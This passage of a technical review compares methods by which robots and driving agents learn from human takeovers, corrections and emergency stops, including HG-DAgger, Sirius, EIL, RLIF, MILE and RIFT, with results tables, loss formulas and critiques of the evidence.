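Each step's weight is its class's target share of the training divided by its actual share of the data, so a class that makes up 10% of the data but should make up 50% of the training gets a weight of 5. The 15 steps correspond to about two seconds, the average reaction time the researchers observed in their operator.

The table shows how the three methods would divide the training if the 100-step log were all the data.

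| Part of the log | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction (steps 48–64) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Drift (steps 40–47) | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Lane keeping (the other 75 steps) | 0% | 45% | 50% |

IWR trains the agent to repeat some of its own drift. Sirius removes the drift from the training data, but it also removes seven good steps (33 to 39) that fall within its 15-step window. If the supervisor were slower to take over, the window would miss the start of the drift. Giving the bad steps zero weight only removes them from the data, whereas preference training on takeover data, such as the method by Cai, Peng and Zhou, pushes the agent away from the actions the supervisor overrode.

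Sirius performed best on all four tasks in the study, two in simulation and two with a real robot arm. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than the best existing methods. The policy got worse when they removed the special treatment of any one class, and of the shares they tried for corrections, 50% worked best. The evidence from the real robot is weaker because they trained each method only once on it and tested it in 32 trials. A single operator supervised each task.

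The researchers also compared Sirius with a method that learns the value of each action. They found that this method struggled to learn which actions were better from the same data, because the supervisor had rescued every failing run and so all the recorded runs ended in success.

Because the data grow with every round, the researchers also tested which runs to delete when storage is limited. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions worked best. With only 500 runs, between 15% and 30% of the total, the policy performed at least as well as with all the data and learned twice as fast.

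### A newer comparison favors discarding

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, October 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about what to keep. It compared the methods in simulation on two household tasks, with four rounds of 25 supervised runs per method. One task used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. The other used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

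| Training data | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (vision-language-action model) | Moving strawberries (diffusion policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (initial policy) | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sirius weights | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| All data, equal weights | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| A second network that adjusts the initial policy's actions | 19.6% | 46.8% |

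On the strawberry task, training on all the data performed very poorly, probably because the policy copied its own bad behavior. On the fridge task, HG-DAgger did better only in later rounds. After one round it reached 51.6%, compared with 70.8% for training on all the data.

It is not clear why the results differ from those of 2020. The IWR experiments used a small network that received exact object positions, while Ai and colleagues used much larger models that worked from images. In their simulations, a person decided when to intervene but a motion planner produced the corrections, so the data contained none of the clumsy or panicked recoveries that human operators sometimes make. Li, Peng and Zhou also tested HG-DAgger and IWR against their own copilot method in driving. The safest conclusion is that corrections are consistently valuable, but the value of the agent's own steps depends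 on the task and the model.

The value of corrections is clearest in a comparison by Ai and colleagues across eight tasks, six of them with real robots. Each initial policy received either 100 more demonstrations or 100 supervised runs with corrections. The average success rate rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with demonstrations and to 93.9% with corrections. Each real-robot figure comes from 25 trials, but the gap is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

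Updating the policy between rounds also helped. Four rounds of 25 runs beat a single round of 100 runs with the initial policy by 10 percentage points on the fridge task and 3.6 points on the strawberry task. The 2020 study found similar results with IWR, which gained about 7 points on the coffee machine task and showed no significant difference on threading. A single round can reveal only the initial policy's mistakes, and an updated policy has more opportunities to make new ones on a longer task.

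As the policies improved, the time supervisors spent in control per run fell by 72% over the four rounds. In *ARMADA* (2025), which detects failures automatically, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA started from a higher rate. These figures depend on the supervisor's trust as well as the robot's skill. *Robot Learning on the Job*, the Sirius paper, interprets rarer and shorter interventions in its appendix as a sign that the person trusts the robot more. A supervisor who trusted the robot too much would also intervene less.

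### Taking over without a jolt

These methods assume that the recorded correction is what the supervisor meant to do. That is doubtful in the first moments of a takeover if the supervisor's controls do not match what the robot is doing. A person at a steering wheel has little trouble with this. The operators in the 2020 study also had little trouble, because they moved a smartphone to shift the robot arm relative to its current position. If the robot instead copies the operator's absolute position, it jumps to that position when the takeover starts.

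Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, avoid the problem by controlling velocity instead of position. Their diffusion policy and the operator's virtual-reality controller both output velocities. When the operator presses a trigger, their velocities immediately replace the policy's, and when they release it, the policy continues. The system constantly stores the latest camera images and robot poses. When a takeover begins, it saves these with the correction, so the training data include the moments that led up to the takeover.

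They tested this on a robot that scoops rice from one bowl into another for 45 seconds.

| Training data | Rice moved, mean of 10 trials |
|---|---|
| 20 full demonstrations | 4.0 g |
| 40 full demonstrations | 19.8 g |
| 20 full demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 35.4 g |
| 60 full demonstrations | 41.0 g |
| 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 49.2 g |

The gain at 40 recordings is convincing. At 60, the gain is small compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 9.4 and 13.5 grams), so it may be due to chance. The set with 40 takeovers was also 46% shorter than the 60 full demonstrations, but that counts only the time the operator spent steering, not watching.

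The rice team also looked for an automatic warning signal like HG-DAgger's doubt. They measured each observation's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. In one trial, the distance rose to about 160 when the weakest policy got its spoon stuck outside the bowl, while it stayed below 100 for two better policies. But the distance also rose when the camera shook, and it didn't predict which of the better policies would move more rice.

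Robot hands are much harder to take over. The operator usually wears a sensor glove that has had no effect until the takeover. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, copying the glove opens the robot's fingers and the drill falls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their system, HandITL, copies the operator's movements since the takeover instead of the position of their hand:

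robot fingertip now − robot fingertip at takeover ≈ human fingertip now − human fingertip at takeover

If the operator keeps still, the right-hand side is zero and the robot's grip does not change. At each step, the system looks for the finger joint angles that best fit this rule, while also helping the fingers pinch, keeping them from colliding and smoothing their motion.

In a task with a small bread clip, HandITL reduced the average jump in the command at takeover by 99.8% compared with copying the glove directly. Direct copying often made the robot drop the tool or let go of the drill's trigger, while with HandITL the robot kept its grip in nearly all of the 30 takeovers on each task.

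A simpler remedy adds the change in the glove's signal since the takeover to the robot's last command. *EgoWild2Dex* and *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (both September 2026) use this rule, which makes the first correction zero by design. Li, Huang and colleagues found that a similar rule greatly reduced the jump but made the work that followed harder, because the fingers gradually drifted out of position. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, operators had to retry a grasp nine times with that rule, eight times with direct copying and once with HandITL. HandITL also cut the average time by 19% compared with direct copying. However, operators succeeded in pressing the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials with HandITL, against 10 of 10 with direct copying, because they needed to get used to the slightly different mapping.

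Ai and colleagues solve the problem mechanically. The operator holds a pair of motorized arms that follow the policy's commands while the robot works on its own, so the arms are already in the right position when the operator takes over. Touching a grip starts the takeover, and letting go ends it. The policy then replans from the corrected position. A short delay after release prevents a brief loss of contact from returning control by accident.

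HandITL also offers a copilot mode, in which the policy keeps control of the arms and the system adds the operator's wrist movements to its commands. When the operator's wrist is still, the addition fades to zero. The executed action is therefore a blend, unlike in HG-DAgger. Li, Huang and colleagues collected an hour of data in each mode and an hour of ordinary remote-controlled demonstrations, then continued training the same policy on each dataset separately. On three long two-handed tasks, policies trained on correction data scored 19% higher on average than those trained on ordinary demonstrations, and copilot data generally worked better than full takeovers. The researchers attribute copilot mode's advantage to small adjustments, which keep the robot closer to the situations its own policy produces. That advantage is tentative, since each policy had only ten trials.

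## Learning from the decision to step in or stay silent

An agent that learns by copying a supervisor's corrections can do the task only about as well as the supervisor. But a person who steers badly in an emergency may still have taken the wheel at the right moment, and an agent can learn from the timing alone. It can also learn from all the times when the person could have stepped in and didn't.

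### Driving until someone takes the wheel

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) trained a real car to stay in its lane using little more than the safety driver's interventions. At each step the agent earned a reward equal to its forward speed, and the run ended when the driver took over. The value of a state is therefore roughly the expected distance to the next takeover. Nobody had to measure the car's position in the lane or define good driving. The agent's only inputs were a single camera image and the car's speed and steering angle.

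The car was a two-seat electric Renault Twizy on a 250-meter stretch of private road. A run also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. Between runs, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the algorithm trained for about 25 seconds. One version of the agent learned directly from the camera image, and another from a compressed description of it that a second network produced.

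| Policy | Training | Average distance between interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| random actions | none | 7.35 m |
| straight ahead at constant speed | none | 22.7 m |
| learned from camera images | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 143.2 m |
| learned from compressed images | 11 runs, 15 minutes | no interventions in 250 m |

Learning to follow a lane in 11 runs is impressive, but these are the best results for each version, and the agent was tested on the same short road where it trained.

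The driver sometimes had to take over because somebody else wanted to use the road, which had nothing to do with the agent's driving. Kendall and colleagues therefore gave the driver an "undo" command that discarded the run and restored the network to its earlier state. In effect, the driver sorted interventions by cause, which most later methods don't do.

The researchers expected the signal to weaken as the agent improved, because a good agent drives a long way between interventions. They also warned that an agent might avoid difficult maneuvers, such as right turns in Britain. Rewarding speed does discourage the agent from avoiding takeovers by staying still, since a car that never moves gets no reward.

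### Good enough until the supervisor objects

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) learns from both the expert's takeover and the silence before it. Spencer and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) added fuller proofs and another experiment.

The method assumes that the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action good enough. While the agent stays within this region, the supervisor does nothing, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the agent leaves the region, the supervisor takes over and brings it back. The agent's main goal is to stay inside the region.

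EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. Despite the letter Q, this is not a sum of future rewards, and a high score is bad. The score only has to satisfy three constraints, where B is a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps the supervisor let pass.
- Q(s, a) > B for steps in a window just before a takeover.
- Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a′) for steps in a correction, where a_h is the human's action and a′ is any other action.

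Training minimizes the total amount by which the score violates them:

loss = Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − B) + Σ max(0, B − Q(s, a)) + λ Σ Σ max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′))

The first sum runs over the good steps, the second over the bad steps, and the last over the corrections and all alternative actions. With B = 0, a good step with a score of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one with a score of −2 adds nothing. EIL therefore only needs to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions, without ranking the acceptable ones. Spencer and colleagues argue that this takes much less data than learning exact values everywhere. As written, the loss is also zero if every state and action has a score of exactly B, so an implementation needs a margin or some other safeguard to rule that solution out.

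In the experiments, B was 0, λ was 1 and the window covered the agent's last 15 steps, or about three meters of driving. This matched how far ahead the agent planned, which the researchers considered more important than the supervisor's reaction time. EIL can also label the start of the correction as bad, since the supervisor takes over in a bad place, but the researchers didn't use this option because their driver was skilled.

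Like DAgger, EIL works in rounds and has a similar guarantee. After N rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in the situations it creates itself. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single score function in hindsight, and γ_N is the average *regret*, or how much worse the learner did than that function on average. For suitably convex losses, γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The guarantee limits violations of the labels, not crashes. If the supervisor is so inconsistent that no score function fits the labels, ε_N stays large however long training lasts.

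The same proof covers a version that uses only the first two sums, so in principle emergency stops are enough. It also covers training on corrections alone, as in HG-DAgger, but there it guarantees only good recoveries. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which an agent first chooses between left and right. Left always leads to a place where the supervisor takes over, and right never does. An agent that goes left and then recovers perfectly has zero loss on corrections, as does an agent that goes right, so only the labels from the timing of interventions distinguish the two.

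They tested EIL on a model car one-tenth the size of a real one. At each step the car chose among 64 preset short paths, using a score with just a few weights for features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The table shows the results for a sharp right turn with a human supervisor.

| Method | Human-controlled steps until collision-free | All steps until collision-free | Final jerkiness of steering |
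|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner than EIL, but EIL drove better afterward. The HG-DAgger policy weaved because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also learned from the smooth stretches where the human did not intervene.

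In simulation, EIL beat all the other methods on both step counts. But the simulated supervisor intervened whenever a score of the same form as the agent's crossed a fixed threshold, which is what EIL assumes. Among the thresholds tested, a middle setting worked best. A strict supervisor kept the agent from making mistakes it could learn from, and a lax one gave it hardly any feedback.

In a car-racing game, the 2021 experiment tested a less reliable supervisor, a neural network that often scored similar-looking states very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first, but both then stopped improving. The researchers think a novice human supervisor might have a similar effect.

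### A penalty for being interrupted

EIL requires someone to choose the length of the window. RLIF, from Luo and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning to assign blame to earlier steps. It gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. It stores the agent's and supervisor's steps together and trains on them with an unmodified off-policy algorithm. Temporal-difference learning then spreads the penalty backward to the steps that led to the intervention.

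RLIF treats a correction as more experience, not as an action to copy. The agent will adopt the supervisor's way of braking, for example, only if it leads to fewer interventions. The supervisor can therefore be bad at the task, as long as they can tell when the agent is doing badly.

To test this, the researchers simulated supervisors who acted according to one policy and judged according to another. Each supervisor used a separate set of learned values to compare their own action with the agent's. If their own action was better by more than a margin δ, they intervened with probability β, such as 95%. Otherwise they intervened with probability 1 − β, or 5% in this example. For comparison, other simulated supervisors intervened at random. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and moving two simulated walking robots forward. A score of 100 corresponds to a good reference policy.

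| Task and the supervisor's own level | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Two-legged walker, about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Two-legged walker, about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| One-legged hopper, about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| One-legged hopper, about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

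With value-based interventions, RLIF far surpassed the weak supervisors, which imitation cannot be expected to do. With a strong supervisor, RLIF's advantage over imitation can disappear. On the walker, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions in 85% of steps scored 112.7, slightly more than RLIF. RLIF's score of 75.1 on the hopper with random interventions is odd, because the timing of those interventions contains no information about good hopping. Some of RLIF's performance must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the small data set it starts with or the supervisor's recorded actions.

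Value-based supervisors are also unusually good at judging when to intervene, because they rely on values that an algorithm learned for the same task. The timing of their interventions therefore gives the agent information about the task reward. When Luo and colleagues made these values less accurate, the agent's performance fell.

The theoretical guarantee has the same dependence. Write V for the value of the policy that RLIF learns, V* for that of the best possible policy, V_exp for that of the supervisor's own actions, and V_ref for that of the *reference policy*, which belongs to the values the supervisor judges by. Then

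V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often actions differ from the supervisor's or from the reference policy's, whichever is more frequent. The guarantee for DAgger is the same except that V_ref does not appear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Suppose the best policy achieves this, the supervisor's own actions are worth 40 and the reference policy 90, with δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The last term is then 10, so DAgger's policy falls short by at most 70 and RLIF's by at most 20.

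This result requires that the supervisor follow the value-based rule with β above one half, and that neither the supervisor's own policy nor the reference policy would cause more interventions than necessary. It also assumes that the learning algorithm has found an optimal policy for the intervention reward. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem compares their worst cases and does not show that RLIF does better in every case.

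A human operator supervised the tests on a real robot arm. The arm learned from camera images to push a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It reached a 100% success rate within six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, it reached 95% in seven rounds. A person's objections are most useful in tasks like this, where a reward function is hard to write.

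### A model of why people stay silent

RLIF gives a silent step a reward of zero without considering how likely the supervisor was to speak up. Korkmaz and Bıyık model that likelihood. In MILE, the probability that a person steps in is

P(intervention) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄(s) − c)

Q(s, a_h) is the value of what the person would do, and Q̄(s) is the average value of what they expect the robot to do. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With c = 1, a person steps in 16% of the time when they expect the robot to do as well as they would, since Φ(−1) = 0.16. If their own action is better by 3, they step in 98% of the time.

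The robot doesn't have these values, but the whole formula can be written in terms of the person's policy instead. In the model, the person picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Two neural networks then learn together. One is the robot's new policy, which stands in for the person's, and the other is the *mental model*, which predicts what the person thinks the robot will do.

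Training combines two losses with equal weight. One trains the policy to reproduce the corrections. The other compares the predicted probability of intervention with what happened at every step, including steps where the person didn't intervene. If the model predicts a 98% chance of intervention and the person does nothing, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, compared with 0.17 for a predicted chance of 16%. To lower the loss, the policy has to give more probability to the kind of action the person accepted. Silence is therefore evidence that the robot's expected action was not much worse than the person's own, and c determines how much worse it could have been.

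The simulated tests covered a lunar-landing game and three robot-arm tasks, with 15 supervised runs each. MILE had the highest success rate or tied for it on every task. RLIF matched it only on peg insertion and was unreliable elsewhere, possibly because it had too little data. In a longer test on two tasks, MILE reached the supervisor's success rate within 10 rounds of one run each and then exceeded it. However, the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so these results show what the method can do if the formula is right.

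The tests with people are therefore more informative. In the first, a robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, MILE's success rate was 80%, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved on the initial policy.

Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same robot, after watching three of its attempts to learn what to expect. They intervened in about 30% to 40% of steps, so a rule that always predicts silence would be right most of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than this rule and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. This supports the formula for one short task with young supervisors who had just watched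 the robot attempt it. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. The model also uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

### The 100-step example under four methods

The methods label the same takeover differently. In the example, the agent starts to drift at step 40, and the supervisor takes over at step 48 and hands back control at step 65.

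| Steps | Reward for speed | EIL | RLIF | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32, lane keeping | speed | good enough | 0 | silence |
| 33–39, lane keeping | speed | bad | 0 | silence |
| 40–46, drift | speed | bad | 0 | silence |
| 47, last step of the drift | speed, then the run ends | bad | −1 | silence |
| 48–64, correction | not used | human action scores best | 0 | intervention, copied |
| 65–100, lane keeping | a new run | good enough | 0 | silence |

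Like Sirius's 15-step window, EIL's covers seven good steps along with the drift. RLIF puts the entire penalty on step 47. With γ = 0.9, and if nothing else goes wrong, RLIF's value estimates from this one run would settle at −1 for step 47, −0.48 for step 40 and −0.23 for step 33. The estimate for step 33 is too low, but more driving corrects it. Most runs that pass through ordinary lane keeping don't lead to a takeover, so the value of lane keeping rises toward zero, while the value of drifting stays low because a takeover usually follows. Good steps from other runs also help offset EIL's mislabeled ones, but each new takeover labels up to 15 more steps as bad, whatever the agent was doing.

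At a constant speed, the reward for speed ranks the steps in the same order as RLIF. With a speed of 1 per step and the same γ, step 47 has a value of 1, step 40 a value of 5.7 and an endless drive a value of 10. Each step's value is 10 plus nine times its RLIF value, which is why the rankings match. The methods differ if the car can choose its speed, and they also differ after step 48, where one run has ended and the other continues.

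MILE treats all eight steps of the drift as silence, and so as weak evidence that the agent was doing well enough.

### Drivers who teach a speed controller

These experiments involved a few trained supervisors or small groups of volunteers. In the 2026 study *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, researchers at Porsche and three universities had 43 ordinary users of driver assistance correct a system that controls only a car's speed, using map data to obey speed limits and slow down for curves. Drivers mostly intervene with this system by pressing the gas pedal because they want to go faster or brake later, not because of danger. The standard system doesn't retain these corrections for the next drive.

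The adaptive version changes its planned speed where the driver intervened. Because people react late and then overreact, the algorithm adjusts the driver's recorded speeds instead of simply copying them. For each pedal press, it stretches the recorded speeds backward to start earlier by half the length of the press, up to three seconds. It then averages the result with the system's own plan and smooths it. For example, a press between 1,000 and 1,100 meters affects the plan from 950 meters on. If the driver went 90 km/h where the system had planned 80, the new plan is about 85. The plan stays the same where the driver didn't intervene.

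Applying the same stretch to the 100-step example would move the start of the correction from step 48 to step 40, where the drift began. This match is partly luck, because the algorithm infers the delay from how long the intervention lasted, and a long intervention isn't always a late one.

The participants drove a 4.5 km country road in a simulator on a moving platform. With each version they made two drives in which they could intervene and one in which they could not, then filled out questionnaires. The adaptive version had already learned from one of the drives with the standard version.

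| Measure | Standard system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with a changed speed setting | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Share of time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

All the differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive system's speeds. The pedal figures are the best evidence that the plan itself improved. The drop in changed speed settings partly reflects how interventions were counted. A setting that the adaptive system remembered from an earlier drive no longer counted as an intervention, although it did save the driver from entering it again.

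All participants drove the standard system first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from. Some of the improvement may reflect practice with the simulator and the road. The researchers had also told participants that the systems would adjust to their preferences in some way. Participants still intervened after two rounds of learning, and one hour was too short to find out whether they would ever stop.

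Six participants gave the adaptive system a lower general rating, and several drivers preferred the standard system overall even though they liked the adaptive one's speeds better. Their main complaint was that they were not told why the car chose its speed. It might drive faster or slower than the displayed speed because of something the driver had done on an earlier drive, and some wanted an icon or a short text to tell them so. The algorithm also learned from every pedal press, including accidental ones, and the drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had wrongly learned. The researchers propose classifying interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place.

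## Why avoiding interventions does not by itself teach the task

The drivers in the Porsche study corrected a system that already had a sensible speed plan. An agent trained with RLIF has much less guidance. Its only penalty is for causing an intervention, so it treats any two behaviors that the supervisor lets pass as equally good. Pronovost and colleagues argue that in many settings an agent has to avoid interventions to do its task well, but that avoiding them is not enough. In their example, a robot may hit a wall, take a wrong path or get stuck, and a supervisor might press the emergency stop for only one or two of these failures.

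### The geometry of avoiding interventions

Their argument uses a policy's *state-action visitation*, a list of how much of its time the agent spends in each state taking each action. Later steps count for less, as they do with rewards:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [p₀(s, a) + γp₁(s, a) + γ²p₂(s, a) + …]

Here pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. We can compute the policy from these entries. For example, if an agent spends 10% of its time in a bend and 7% of its time steering left in that bend, it steers left there with probability 0.7.

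Not every list is possible, since a car can't spend time in a bend without first driving into it. The time spent in a state must equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from earlier states:

Σ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × d(s) + γ × Σ T(s | s′, a′) × μ(s′, a′)

The left-hand sum runs over all actions in s, and the right-hand sum over all earlier states s′ and actions a′. Here d(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and T(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. These equations are linear because they only add the entries and multiply them by fixed numbers. With finitely many states and actions, the possible lists therefore form a *polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

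The intervention rate is also linear in μ. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes, the rate is the sum of φ(s, a) × μ(s, a) over all states and actions. The policies with the fewest interventions therefore always form a *face* of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole flat side. A cut gem lowered onto a table without turning likewise first touches it with one of these. An algorithm that only minimizes interventions does not distinguish between the points on that face.

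Suppose an agent makes a single choice between staying, advancing and falling, and its task is to advance. A policy gives each action a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each action.

- A supervisor who objects to every departure from the best action stops the agent for staying and for falling. The face is one corner, "always advance", and avoiding interventions solves the task.
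- A supervisor who objects only to the disaster stops the agent for falling. The face is the whole edge between staying and advancing, including "never move".
- A supervisor who presses the button with the same probability whatever the agent does leaves the whole triangle, because every policy causes the same number of stops.

The size of the face therefore measures how informative the supervisor is. The number of interventions is a poor substitute, because someone who presses the button at random may do so constantly without ruling out any policy. A better algorithm cannot find the right point on a large face from interventions alone, because the supervisor who objects only to falling would make the same interventions if the task were to hold position, and staying would then be the right choice.

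### A lander that stays off the ground

Pronovost and colleagues show the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a target area. They recorded an expert's flights and identified conditions that never occurred in them, such as certain vertical speeds. A simulated supervisor then stopped any run in which one of these conditions occurred.

Agents trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. Their behavior also varied widely between training runs, as expected if many policies are equally good at avoiding interventions. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the RLIF agent bounced up and down while moving forward slowly. In driving, one version of the copilot agent by Li, Peng and Zhou stopped moving.

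### Letting the prior policy choose

Most robots under supervision already have a policy that works to some extent. It may come from imitating demonstrations, from training in a simulator or from hand-written rules. Pronovost and colleagues use this *prior policy*, π₀, to choose among the policies that avoid interventions. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected sum of

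γᵗ × [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

over the steps of a run. The first term penalizes interventions, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior policy. The weight ω sets the balance between them, and ω = 0 gives RLIF's objective.

For a single choice, the solution fits on one line. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. This requires cost(a) + ω × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) to be the same for every action, and solving for π(a) gives

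π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(−cost(a)/ω)

If the supervisor objects only to falling, a stop has a cost of 1, and ω = 0.5, the factor is 1 for staying and advancing and exp(−2), or 0.135, for falling. The table covers two starting points, a uniform reference, which favors no action, and a prior policy that usually advances but falls too often.

| | Stay | Advance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference × factor, up to a constant | 1 | 1 | 0.135 |
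| Learned policy (divided by the total, 2.135) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Prior policy | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prior policy × factor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.041 |
| Learned policy (divided by the total, 0.741) | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

With the uniform reference, the agent learns not to fall but is as likely to stay as to advance. With the prior policy as the reference, it advances 81% of the time, up from 60%. The stops removed most of the falling, but the six-to-one preference for advancing over staying came entirely from the prior policy. As ω shrinks toward zero, the probability of falling vanishes and the probabilities of staying and advancing approach 1/7 and 6/7, the point on the triangle's edge closest to the prior policy.

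In a longer task, a cost can arrive many steps after the action that caused it. RIFT handles this with residual Q-learning, a 2023 method for adapting a policy to an added reward. It learns a value Q_R that covers only the added part, here the penalty for interventions:

Q_R(s, a) = −φ(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of ω × ln Σ π₀(a′ | s′) × exp(Q_R(s′, a′)/ω)

The new policy is proportional to π₀(a | s) × exp(Q_R(s, a)/ω), the same rule as before with future stops included. These formulas do not use the prior policy's reward. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that the method therefore also works for prior policies that only imitate demonstrations.

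The algorithm is short:

1. Run the current policy under supervision until the run finishes or the supervisor stops it.
2. Store every step with a reward of −1 if the supervisor pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the policy by residual Q-learning.
4. Repeat until the supervisor rarely intervenes.

Emergency stops can also help an agent that knows its reward. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) ends runs early when the agent has little left to learn from them, which greatly reduces the experience it needs but slightly lowers its final performance. The reward defines the task in that setting, whereas in RIFT the prior policy has to define it.

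An agent can learn more than a fixed penalty teaches if the supervisor also provides corrections. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reward the person has in mind is the prior policy's unknown reward plus a *residual reward*, a weighted sum of features of the agent's behavior. It estimates the weights by comparing these features in the corrections with those the current policy produces in a simulator, then applies residual Q-learning. Chen, Tang and colleagues report that it needed fewer interventions than the methods they compared it with. Unlike RIFT, MEReQ requires a simulator and features chosen by hand.

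### When the penalty is certain to help

The first version of the paper, which Pronovost and colleagues titled *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, contains a proof that residual Q-learning finds the policy that maximizes the RIFT objective. A second theorem concerns when the penalty moves the agent toward the expert. Let Ψ measure how far the agent's action probabilities are from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If the reward for action a in state s rises slightly, Ψ changes in proportion to

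μ_agent(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)

Rewarding what the agent does more often than the expert widens the gap between them, and penalizing it narrows the gap. Summed over all states and actions, this means that a small penalty for interventions helps if the supervisor would stop the agent more often than they would stop the expert. This also holds for a supervisor who sees only the state and not the action.

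A supervisor who presses the button without regard to the agent's behavior fails the condition, because they would stop both equally often. A supervisor who intervenes whenever the agent is about to finish the task would be worse. The theorem covers only small changes to the reward, so it does not guarantee that repeated training ends at the expert's policy.

### Experiments with simulated supervisors

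The supervisors in the experiments were also simulated. In the main experiments, an expert trained on the real reward stopped the agent whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a margin B. For Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues set B to 5, 3 and 1 for supervisors that gave little, medium and much information. The prior policies imitated the expert with varying success. The researchers tested the trained agents without a supervisor.

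RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF in every comparison, and the difference was largest when the interventions were least informative. The best ω also rose as the interventions became less informative. A value within a factor of ten of the best was usually good enough, so ω needs little tuning.

The next test added a reaction delay, so the stop came some steps after the action that triggered it. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

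| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16 | 99% ± 0 |
| 8 | 27% ± 25 | 100% ± 0 |
| 20 | 35% ± 27 | 99% ± 0 |
| 32 | 1% ± 2 | 99% ± 0 |
| 64 | 2% ± 3 | 99% ± 1 |

A late stop penalizes the wrong step, which matters most when an agent must learn the whole task from the penalties. RIFT's agent presumably tolerates late stops because its prior policy already covers most of the task. However, every stop within a test had the same delay, which is easier to learn from than delays that vary, as a person's would.

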